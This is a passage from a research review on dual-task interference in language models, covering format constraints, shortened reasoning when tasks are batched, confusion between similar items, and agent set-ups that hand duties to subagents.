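Software often needs a model's output in a fixed format, such as JSON. Keeping to the format is a standing duty, like adding a status tag, and researchers have measured its effect on performance more directly than that of progress reports. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems, with and without a required format.

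When asked to reply in a set format, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by between 0.9 and 6.6 points. Of the four commercial models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, but the three newer ones did slightly better with the format. Most of the loss came from the request for a format. Adding software that forced the output to be valid raised the share of valid replies from the open-weight models from 56 to 92 percent and lowered their accuracy by less than 2 more points.

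Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added something close to a matched-length control. Besides a short prompt and a detailed JSON template, models got a prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose. These are the percentages of hard maths problems they solved:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
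| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points from the extra detail and another 19 from the JSON. All its answers were readable, so the model kept to the format but did worse at the maths. This is strong evidence that a reporting format can lower performance on the primary task, though the model is old and fairly weak.

Claude Haiku 4.5's drop has a simpler cause. The output length limit cut off almost half of its JSON answers. With a limit four times as high, it solved 84.0 percent, more than it had solved with detailed prose under the lower limit. A simpler JSON template with one field for reasoning caused no drop even under the lower limit. That may be why Lee and colleagues found no drop for the same model, since their formats asked only for the reasoning and the answer.

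The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than it looks in the table. It scored 93 percent with detailed JSON in one batch, but 60 and 63 percent in two later reruns, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's system. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems when it had to use JSON, but there were only 133 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

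In both studies, models often did better when the problem was solved before the answer was formatted. When Fan told models to solve the problem first and then fill in the JSON, Haiku recovered about 80 percent of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87 percent. Lee and colleagues used a second call to convert a finished answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two.

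## Does the model simply think less about each task?

A model given several tasks in one prompt usually writes less reasoning about each than it would if given them separately. It may then fail tasks that need long reasoning because it stops too early, even if the tasks' contents don't conflict and it has plenty of room left to write.

### Combining tasks the model can already solve

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, in which Chenpan Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on eight datasets and Claude Opus 5 on one. For each model, they kept only the tasks it had solved alone in all three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 tasks from one dataset into a single prompt. They measured single-task scores in new runs, so lucky successes during selection could not exaggerate the drop in scores.

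Accuracy still fell on six of the eight datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points with ten questions per prompt. The two exceptions were sets of short questions that need little reasoning. Context limits don't explain the drop, since most responses used less than a quarter of the context the model could handle.

To see how the open-weight models divided their reasoning, Li and colleagues labelled the tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the model to name the label whenever it turned to that task. They counted the tokens after each label and found an approximate power law:

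share of its usual reasoning that each task gets ≈ k^m

Here k is the number of tasks in the prompt. If m were 0, every task would get its full reasoning. If m were −1, the model would write the same total however many tasks it had. The median m was −0.54, about halfway between, which gives these figures:

| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task | Total reasoning, relative to one task |
| --- | --- | --- |
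| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 |

Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget, though the total is not fixed. Models also differ widely. For Qwen3.8 27B, the median m was only −0.15, so each of ten tasks would get about 71 percent of the reasoning it gets when done alone.

Long and short traces shrink by roughly the same proportion, but some tasks need a larger share of their trace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model normally writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question but needs only 200, and writes 10,000 on a hard one but needs 6,000. With two tasks in the prompt, the traces shrink to about 690 and 6,900 tokens, and the model solves both. With ten tasks, they shrink to 290 and 2,900, and it solves only the easy one.

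Li and colleagues call tasks that fail in this way *fragile*. Each model tended to fail on the same tasks at every prompt size (correlation 0.81, corrected for noise), but different models tended to fail on different tasks (0.24). Fragility therefore depends on how a model handles a task, not only on how hard the task is.

### Is the lost reasoning the cause?

Li and colleagues also tested whether shorter reasoning alone could cause these failures. They gave models one task at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had reached in the combined prompt. Accuracy fell even further than in the combined prompt, and again fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning. Shorter reasoning could therefore be enough to explain the drop in the combined prompt. But the comparison is imperfect, because cutting a model off abruptly probably hurts accuracy more than letting it finish a shorter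 line of reasoning.

The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5, because Li and colleagues did not measure its reasoning on each task. With six random GPQA questions per prompt, its output per question fell by 18 percent, much less than the 62 percent cut in reasoning that the median power law implies. Something besides reduced reasoning may therefore have contributed to its 7-point loss.

They then used fragility to save tokens, by putting robust tasks into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or alone. On the full GPQA-Diamond set, including questions that the models could not reliably solve, the changes relative to asking one question at a time were these:

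| Grouping | Accuracy, average of eight models | Tokens, average of eight models | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5 | Tokens, Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six random questions | −10.5 points | −61% | −0.9 points | −18% |
| By measured fragility | +0.2 points | −33% | −0.4 points | −24% |

Across seven of the datasets, the method saved 43 percent of tokens with no loss of accuracy on average. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, almost every task was so fragile that the method did not change it. Measuring fragility also requires running each task many times first. When a simple program instead predicted fragility from the wording of new questions, Claude Opus 5 saved almost no tokens and lost 2 points of accuracy.

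This method's success shows that models often write more reasoning than they need. But shorter reasoning isn't necessarily the cause of the failures, because a fragile task in a small group also has fewer other tasks to interfere with it.

### A second problem or just more text?

Li and colleagues had no control that added text without adding a task. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems alone, in pairs, and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets:

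| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | With a second problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 67.0% (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 65.0% (19,630) |

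Gemini 3 Flash lost 15.8 points when given a second problem and 2.5 when given Shakespeare text instead, which leaves 13.3 points attributable to solving another problem. The same difference is 14.2 points for Gemma, between 5 and 6 for Qwen and Kimi, and zero for gpt-oss. These figures probably understate the effect of the second problem, because the Shakespeare text is far longer than a maths problem and, in further tests, reasoning became shorter as more text was added.

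Rodionov and colleagues also scored the two problems separately for four of the models, with each problem appearing once first and once second. Gemini solved 68.3 percent of the first problems and 65.8 percent of the second, compared with 80.3 percent after Shakespeare. Unlike in the formatting and counting experiments, both tasks clearly got worse in the same condition, by more than the added text can explain. Qwen showed a similar pattern on programming problems, solving 87 percent alone, 85 percent after Shakespeare, and 78 percent of both the first and second problems in a pair.

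On GPQA-Diamond, the irrelevant Shakespeare text sometimes lowered accuracy more than a second question did. Gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent with the irrelevant text and to 64.0 percent with a second question. Qwen also scored slightly lower with the irrelevant text than with a second question, but the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. Without this control, the drop in both models' accuracy would have seemed to come from having two questions to answer.

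The maths results are also a problem for the budget explanation. Qwen wrote less reasoning per problem after Shakespeare than with a second problem, yet solved more problems. Gpt-oss wrote about a third less after Shakespeare and did equally well. If only the amount of reasoning mattered, both models should have done worse after Shakespeare.

### Stopping the checks sooner

The model shortened its reasoning mostly after it had found an answer. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens when the prompt contained only the problem, and after 698 when it also contained text from Shakespeare. The text after that point, where a model typically checks its work, shrank by 36 percent.

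A model might check less because its earlier reasoning went differently. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The reasoning up to that point was identical:

| Irrelevant text in the prompt | Traces that ended | Traces that continued with "Wait" | Traces that continued with "But" |
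| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 20% |

The added text therefore made this model more likely to stop, but the result was less consistent in other models. The Shakespeare text barely changed when Gemma 4 31B stopped, although an earlier question and answer in the conversation did. In one comparison, the share of Gemma's traces that ended rose from 35 to 57 percent with the earlier exchange.

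Making a model continue reasoning recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning traces that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and added the words "Wait, let's check everything again." With the plays still in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent. When they removed the plays but kept the same trace, it rose to 71.8 percent, close to its usual 72.7. Without the plays, Qwen reached only 69.3 percent, compared with its usual 74.5.

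Training a small model to keep its reasoning long gave a similar result. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the original model wrote 1,611 reasoning tokens per maths problem and solved 89.1 percent of the problems. The retrained model wrote 2,606 tokens and solved 89.8 percent, compared with 96.1 percent when there was no conversation beforehand. Retraining restored most of the reasoning length but very little of the accuracy. Added context therefore seems to affect the quality of the reasoning as well as its quantity.

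### When shorter reasoning does no harm

Shorter reasoning traces can also improve results. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 batches of up to 15 questions from the same dataset, a technique called batch prompting. Across 13 benchmarks, reasoning per question fell by 76 percent, while average accuracy rose from 75.0 to 78.2 percent.

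Part of the improvement came from questions on which a model had reasoned for too long. One question asked DeepSeek-R1 to join the last letters of five names. Given only this question, the model found the right answer early but kept checking for more than 5,000 tokens, until the request timed out with no answer, which Srivastava and colleagues counted as an error. When the question was part of a batch, the model answered correctly. Similar questions in a batch may also have helped by showing what form the answers should take.

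Li and colleagues could hardly have found such gains on tasks that a model already solved every time. When they scored whole datasets, most models were more accurate on the two easiest with six questions per prompt, by up to 6.7 points. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often correct. Removing a failed line of reasoning from an incorrect trace also helped the model reach the right answer. A long trace may therefore be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

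Difficulty explains much of the disagreement between these studies. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with several problems per prompt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96 percent of school-level maths problems whether they came alone or together, but its accuracy on AIME problems fell from 81.7 to 52.5 percent. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since Srivastava and colleagues found that o1 scored 3 points higher on difficult GPQA questions when given 15 per prompt instead of one. But they used only 100 questions per dataset, so that gain could be chance.

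The prompt and the scoring may also affect measured accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' test, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a point of accuracy on the school-level problems, with 3 to 12 of them in each prompt. In *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the same model's accuracy on these problems fell from 90.2 to 55.8 percent with only two per prompt. Pan and colleagues told models to put each answer in a box, while the standard instruction in *ConPress* was to put a single final answer in a box. Some of the larger drop may therefore come from answers the scoring program could not find.

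Pan and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions, and that weaker models used much of their reasoning on the first question. Models trained to reason briefly lost less accuracy when given several problems at once. One such model solved 88 percent of a set of maths problems given one at a time, compared with 93 percent for the model it was based on. With nine problems per prompt, it solved 66 percent and the original model solved 49 percent.

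### A limit or a habit?

The main theories of human working memory attribute dual-task interference to limited capacity. The models in these experiments had capacity to spare, at least in the number of tokens they could write. Rodionov and colleagues allowed 80,000 reasoning tokens per prompt, and no model averaged much more than 40,000 for a pair of olympiad problems. The models cut their reasoning short even though the limit left room for more.

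Deng and colleagues found another difference from a shared capacity. They added various things to a maths prompt and measured how much two small models shortened their reasoning on the original problem:

| Added to the prompt | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statement | 15% | 9% |
| The question "1+1=?" | 43% | 49% |
| A hard maths question | 49% | 46% |

On Barrouillet and Camos's account, "1+1" should barely interfere with another task because it takes so little time. But adding it shortened these models' reasoning about as much as adding a hard question did, so the presence of a second question mattered much more than the work it required. Deng and colleagues don't report accuracy for these pairs, so their table shows that the models wrote less but not whether they did worse.

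Models do not seem to manage their reasoning well when a real limit applies, either. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models maths exams with a fixed number of reasoning tokens for the whole exam and told them how many points each question was worth. On 20-question exams, the models reasoned much more on early questions than on late ones (correlation between position and effort −0.48), but hardly more on questions worth more points (correlation between points and effort 0.11). When asked to plan, they spread their effort more evenly but did not shift it towards the questions worth more points.

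If a model ignores the points awarded for each task, changing them will reveal only one place on its trade-off curve. Changing the order of the tasks would probably move such a model further along the curve.

Shorter reasoning also can't explain every drop in dual-task performance. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't count as far after following a chain of links, even though reasoning does little to improve counting in that test for most models.

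### What the account predicts about similar tasks

If a model shortens its reasoning based only on the number of tasks, the type of second task shouldn't matter. Accuracy on a maths problem would fall as much beside another maths problem as beside a programming problem, so the domain effect would be zero. Total accuracy could still fall more for a pair of maths problems than for a maths problem and a trivia question, but only because the first pair contains two fragile tasks instead of one.

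Li and colleagues always combined tasks from the same dataset, so their results can't test this prediction. Deng and colleagues came closer by giving a model either four questions of one kind or a mixture of science, programming and maths. These are the average reasoning tokens per question:

| Questions | One per prompt | Four per prompt | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 4,852 | 2,294 | 53% |
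| Programming | 2,353 | 697 | 70% |
| Maths | 2,286 | 1,124 | 51% |
| Mixture | 2,863 | 1,337 | 53% |

Mixing the three kinds of question shortened reasoning about as much as using a single kind did, as the budget account predicts. However, Deng and colleagues did not report accuracy for the mixture, and the average reasoning length could hide a difference between the three kinds.

Rodionov and colleagues found something similar for text that contained no second task. They replaced Shakespeare with proofs of olympiad lemmas, which are much closer in subject to the problems. The two models they tested then wrote 6 or 7 percent less reasoning, but their accuracy changed by no more than half a point.

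Even if the model cuts its reasoning equally for similar and dissimilar pairs of tasks, similar tasks might still reduce accuracy more by interfering in some other way. To test this, an experimenter could pair the same maths problem with another maths problem in one prompt and with a programming problem in another, then compare attempts with equally long reasoning. If the model still did worse on the original problem when it was paired with maths, the length of its reasoning could not explain the difference.

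## Do the contents of the two tasks get mixed up inside the model?

A model may also do worse on two tasks because it mixes up similar items from them, even though everything in its context stays available. A model that keeps two patients' records might give one patient's blood pressure when asked for the other's, however long it reasons. If so, similar tasks should interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones, which the thinking-budget account does not predict.

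### Finding the right item and misreading it

The most detailed evidence comes from a test with only one task. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed a model 24 letters in a version of *n*-back, the task that Liang and colleagues ran with grids. When *n* is 2, the last letter of R, T, K, T is a match because it repeats the letter two places back. The last letter of R, T, K, R is a *lure*, a letter that repeats at the wrong distance, in this case three places back. People often mistake lures for matches.

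A model that always answered "match" would catch every match, so Gong scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how far apart the model's responses to matches and non-matches are, relative to how much they vary. Chance performance gives a d′ of 0, while catching 84 percent of matches and wrongly accepting 16 percent of non-matches gives about 2.

Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at *n* = 1 to 0.91 at *n* = 4. At *n* = 2, the median model accepted 79 percent of the lures that were one place off as matches, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

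There are two explanations for such errors. On the *precision* account, the model can't focus sharply enough on one position, so its attention lands partly or wholly on the wrong letter. On the *interference* account, attention lands on the right letter, but the other letters still influence the decision.

To tell them apart, Gong examined the models' attention heads, the components that each compute a set of attention weights. Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task, then checked where they attended when the model missed a true match. They attended somewhere other than the right letter on a median of 16, 7 and 8 percent of misses at *n* = 2, 3 and 4. On the rest, they attended to the right letter, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

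Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to the pattern in the medians. Its attention was elsewhere on 68 percent of misses at *n* = 2 and 51 percent at *n* = 3, so its misses alone do not rule out the precision account.

When a model wrongly accepted a lure as a match, its attention was usually on the lure. Gong argues that the mistake is accepting the lure despite its wrong distance, not attending to it, because these heads locate earlier copies of the current letter and the lure is such a copy. To test whether the models had information about the distance, Gong trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given a match and a lure, the probe rated the match higher almost every time (a median of 100 percent at *n* = 2 and 98 percent at *n* = 3). The models' own answers rated the match higher 63 and 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give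 50. The probe also correctly identified most of the lures that the model had accepted.

### Removing the other letters

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Gong also altered the models' activity directly:

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter identity of all items except the target | +0.60 |
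| Remove an equally large random part of the activity | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's own letter identity | −1.54 |

Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. Models wrongly accepted far fewer non-matches but caught about as many true matches. Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back with blurring than at 2-back without it.

This comparison distinguishes the two accounts less clearly than it seems to. Blurring a lure's letter would also help a model that had mistakenly attended to the lure, while sharpening would focus that model's attention more strongly on the lure. The probe is better evidence because it shows that the models had computed the distance but made little use of it.

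Gong explains the results with a simple model of the decision. In slightly simplified notation:

d′ = (s − (1 − r)b) / √((1 − r)²v + z)

Here *s* is how far a true match moves the decision towards "match", and *b* is how far the other letters move non-matches in the same direction. The other letters also add random variation *v* to the variation *z* from other sources. The experimenter removes a fraction *r* of the other letters' content.

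With the invented values s = 3, b = 1, v = 3 and z = 1, d′ is 2/2 = 1 when nothing is removed. Removing half the other letters' content raises it to 2.5/√1.75, or about 1.9. Sharpening one head achieves less because it removes only that head's share of the stray content, and many heads contribute. In the experiment, removing half the other letters' content worked better than removing all of it (+0.60 against +0.46). Gong's model does not explain this, since the formula implies that removing all of it should work best.

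The models had at most 14 billion parameters. They were given only one task, so the study shows interference between items within a task, not between two tasks. The design of language models does not make such interference inevitable. Gong trained small two-layer networks of the same general type only on *n*-back, and the best ones did about equally well at every *n*. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already found that a two-layer network could learn such tasks perfectly, while ordinary language models stored several items in overlapping form. The overlap therefore seems to come from what models learn in general training.

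### Old values that get in the way

An agent's work is more likely to involve tracking changing facts than matching letters. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this kind of tracking with a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category.

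The test showed severe *proactive interference*, the psychological term for earlier material harming memory for later material. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually many were words that had never appeared in it.

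More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream the same length and changed only the number of categories to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5 percent with all 46. This resembles giving a model more to do without more to read. But the duties were all of one kind, so the test can't show whether different kinds would have interfered less. Having to give a longer list of answers may also have caused some of the errors.

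Telling the model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers then tended to be values given just before that instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange, with a question about the current values and a made-up reply, and then presenting the last 120 updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

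People differ from the models in both respects. In experiments Wang and Sun cite, people's accuracy levelled off as old associations accumulated, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. In other experiments they cite, people could discard material when told to. The tests of the models ended in May 2025 and do not cover current models.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the latest value in each category or, in an added test, the first. The added test measures *retroactive interference*, in which later material impairs memory for earlier material. With three values per category, accuracy was about 94 percent on both tests. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest.

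All 39 models coped better with retroactive interference, where new material disrupts old, than with proactive interference, where old material disrupts new. People usually show the reverse in comparable tests, although long practice on the old material can change that. The gap varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Individual scores need some caution, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values even though, with 300 values, GPT-5's accuracy was 38 percent and o1's was 100 percent.

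When models failed to give the latest value, 56 percent of the errors were other values from the same category and only 0.7 percent came from a different category. In most of the rest, the model gave no value at all. Confusion between similar items would produce this pattern. But a model asked for a tool can also reject "Pollock" just because it isn't a tool, so the figures don't prove that the categories were separate inside the model.

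### Why shared machinery makes tasks collide

These studies concern similar items, but a theory from psychology and neuroscience extends the idea to whole tasks. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen object that most theories assume a limit on multitasking without explaining it. They propose that tasks interfere because they share *representations*, the patterns of activity a network uses to encode information. On this view, two tasks can conflict even if people don't have one central, limited resource.

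*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that controls a simulated drone over an ocean. The network has two inputs, a GPS location and a camera image. It can report where something is in the image or what kind of object it is. Each combination of an input and an output is a task, so there are four tasks.

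Suppose the drone has to do two of these tasks at once, using the GPS to mark a position and the image to name the object. The tasks have different inputs and outputs, but they can still interfere because the network has also learned to guess from the GPS which object is likely in an area. If it uses the same hidden units (the units between input and output) for both GPS tasks, switching them on to mark the position also sends a guess to the object output.

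Say the image shows a whale with a strength of 4, while the GPS location suggests a boat with a strength of 5. The numbers are invented, and the network names whichever object has more support:

| Condition | Support for whale | Support for boat | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the object alone | 4 | 0 | Whale |
| Both tasks, shared hidden units | 4 | 5 | Boat (wrong) |
| Both tasks, separate hidden units | 4 | 0 | Whale |
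| Both tasks, shared units, GPS also suggests a whale | 9 | 0 | Whale |

The last row shows that sharing representations does harm only when the tasks conflict. Similarly, one light could help or hurt people's judgement of the other in Bonnel's experiment. In an earlier paper, Musslick and Cohen also found that the harm from shared representations depends on how much the tasks conflict.

Separate units prevent the error, but the network then has to learn to read the GPS once for each task. Ravi and colleagues varied the proportion of hidden units that the tasks shared. The more they shared, the faster the network learned and the more errors it made when it did two tasks at once. Some errors remained even with no shared units. A network trained to do two tasks together learned more slowly but developed more separate representations.

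In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) turned this into a rule for predicting how many tasks a network can do at once. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other, as the GPS guess does. The predicted limit is the size of the largest set of tasks with no such conflicts. In 480 small trained networks, this limit almost perfectly matched the number of tasks each network could do at once with at least 90 percent accuracy.

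Petri and colleagues calculated that the number of tasks a network can run together, out of a random selection, grows much more slowly than the network does. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved that networks of any layout face a trade-off between multitasking and the density of their connections. Both analyses simplify the problem. Petri and colleagues, for example, treat any two tasks as either fully in conflict or not in conflict at all.

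In the theory, these networks multitask by doing both tasks in a single pass from input to output. A language model, however, makes a new pass for every token and can finish one answer before it starts the next. The theory therefore applies only if one task stays active inside the model while it works on the other.

### Competing tasks inside language models

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the neurons a task activates in a language model also respond to other tasks, although the paper studies interference during training.

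*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a conflict while a model is answering. It reports attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the current task. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B has to name a country's capital, one head's output translates to "cities". Similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

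Yang and colleagues then gave the model examples that fitted two tasks. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, which could be read as either the missile's maker or the place it was made. The prompt then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts like this activated the heads for the intended task less and those for the competing task more. On other prompts that the model got wrong, artificially strengthening the heads for the intended task corrected some of the answers.

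Yang and colleagues describe the evidence on competing tasks as initial. The model also had only one task to do and misjudged which one it was, whereas in a dual-task experiment it would have to do both. Still, the result shows that a second task can be partly active inside a model and weaken the first, as the network theory requires.

But partly active tasks aren't always harmful. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models a mixture of examples from several different tasks and found that they could carry out more than one task in a single computation. Internally, the models blended their representations of the tasks, and larger models were better at matching the mixture of tasks in the examples. A blend can therefore preserve several tasks at once. However, a model that spreads its probability over several answers still has to write one of them,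 and a dual-task test requires the right one in each place.

### What this predicts about similar tasks

In both the readout model and the network theory, the loss in performance depends on how much the tasks overlap, and Gong's formula shows how this leads to a domain effect. Suppose a model has no interference when it does a task alone, so b = 0 and v = 0. With s = 3 and z = 1 as before, d′ is 3. A dissimilar second task adds a little variation (v = 0.5) but no push towards a particular wrong answer, so d′ falls to 2.45, a drop of 0.55. A similar one adds more variation (v = 3) and a push (b = 1), so d′ falls to 1, a drop of 2. The domain effect is the difference between these drops, 1.45, whereas the budget account predicts zero.

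On this account, similarity matters when it could lead the model to mistake an item from one task for an item from the other. This resembles Oberauer's view of interference in people, and it may explain why similar distractors did no harm on CogLoadBench's chains, which use distinct names.

Performance on both tasks should drop, because each task supplies distractors for the other. If the pattern Chattaraj and Raj found for values also holds for tasks, the drop should be larger for the task whose information arrives later.

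### An experiment to separate the two accounts

An experimenter could give a model the records of two patients, with their entries mixed together. The primary task is to answer questions about patient A, and the second is to answer questions about patient B. Each record contains either blood pressures or meals, which gives two similar pairs and two dissimilar ones. The number of entries, the length of the text and the form of the questions stay the same across all four pairs.

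The experimenter would run every pair twice, first letting the model reason as it likes and then making it reason about each patient for as long as it does when it has only that patient. With invented costs in percentage points, the two accounts predict:

| Account | Similar, free reasoning | Dissimilar, free reasoning | Similar, full reasoning | Dissimilar, full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
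| Less reasoning per task | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed-up contents | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Both could be partly right, in which case full reasoning would reduce the cost but leave a difference between similar and dissimilar pairs.

The questions must require some reasoning, such as whether the last three readings call for a change of dose. Questions that only require looking up the latest value would bias the test against the budget account, because Wang and Sun found that reasoning models were generally no better than ordinary ones at such lookups. The second task must also be demanding. Dai and Fan had to exclude GPT-5.6 Terra from their counting experiment because their calibration had left it with hardly any second task.

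The wrong answers would be as informative as the scores. A model that gives patient B's blood pressure for patient A has mixed up the records. If the model had instead stopped reasoning too early, its errors should have no particular connection with patient B. In a model with public weights, the experimenter could also blur patient B's readings internally while the model answers about patient A, as Gong did with the letters. If the contents were interfering, the blurring should recover much of the loss in similar pairs and little in dissimilar ones.

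## Does giving the second duty to a separate process remove the cost?

A developer can give the second task to a separate model, whereas a person can't hand part of their working memory to someone else. If each model has only one task in its context, the tasks can't interfere there, and the score on each should return from D to S. It can't rise above S unless the second process uses a better model, better information or more reasoning. The two processes also have to exchange information, which can go wrong.

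Separation helps with some tasks. Lee and colleagues often improved accuracy by formatting an answer in a second call, and Li and colleagues avoided losses by moving fragile tasks into smaller groups. But those tasks can be done one after another. An agent has to watch for something while it does its other work, so that duty is harder to give to a separate process.

### Lists, nudges and teams

Liu and Gabriel ran PM-Bench, their simulated week of errands, with several kinds of help:

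- With a *to-do list*, the agent rewrote a list of up to five pending errands at every step.
- With *nudges*, a program periodically prompted the agent to check its channels, at times unrelated to the cues. The agent could turn the nudges on itself, or they came automatically every 30 or 60 simulated minutes.
- In a *team*, three subagents watched for events, status changes and changes of plan. Each suggested channels to check and errands that might be due. A program made all the suggested checks, and a coordinator then chose the activity and the errands.

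The table gives the average Set-F1 score of eight models, with totals for mistaken actions and checks. The last column covers errands whose cue appeared only in a channel other than the clock.

| Set-up | Set-F1 | Mistaken actions | Checks | Hidden-channel errands done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent, no help | 60.0% | 199 | 106 | 3.3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 | 1.7% |
| Optional nudges | 65.1% | 178 | 130 | 10.0% |
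| Nudge every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 | 10.8% |
| Nudge every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 | 15.8% |
| Coordinator and subagents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 | 5.0% |

Optional nudges gave the best average, but much of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0 to 71.9. Without Qwen3-8B, the averages are 62.6 with no help, 64.1 with optional nudges and 65.0 with the to-do list. Each model ran the week only once per set-up, so some of that jump may be luck. The best set-up also varied by model, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest with optional nudges (79.1) and GPT-5.3-Codex with no help (78.9).

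The to-do list cut mistaken actions by a third, but a list of errands doesn't include what is in an email the agent never opens. With automatic nudges, the agents caught more hidden events but also made more than twice as many mistakes.

### Why more checking did not mean better timing

The team made about 16 times as many checks as the single agent. This raised the success rate on errands that depended on the clock from 46 to 60 percent. But success fell from 79 to 45 percent on errands with a cue in the scene, which required no checking, and from 45 to 11 percent on errands announced on an earlier day.

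To do a hidden errand on time, an agent has to open the right channel, recognise which errand the news makes due, and select that errand at the same step. Extra checks help only with opening the right channel, and they add text that the coordinator has to sort through. Even the team averaged only 2.6 checks per step, with 11 channels to choose from.

The way the team divided the work may have caused some of the failures. The subagents nominated errands before the results of the checks came back, so only the coordinator could connect the two. Its prompt listed the current step and the subagents' suggestions as evidence and included a warning against speculative choices. If the coordinator had little access to earlier days, that would explain why it missed so many errands announced then, but Liu and Gabriel did not test this.

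They did test a different way of making the final choice, by replaying the same runs and selecting every errand that at least two of the three subagents had nominated. The share of hidden-channel errands done rose to 16.7 percent, the highest of any set-up, but mistaken actions rose to 655 and the overall score fell to 37.2 percent. Some of the extra successes may have been lucky guesses, since the subagents had nominated the errands without seeing the results.

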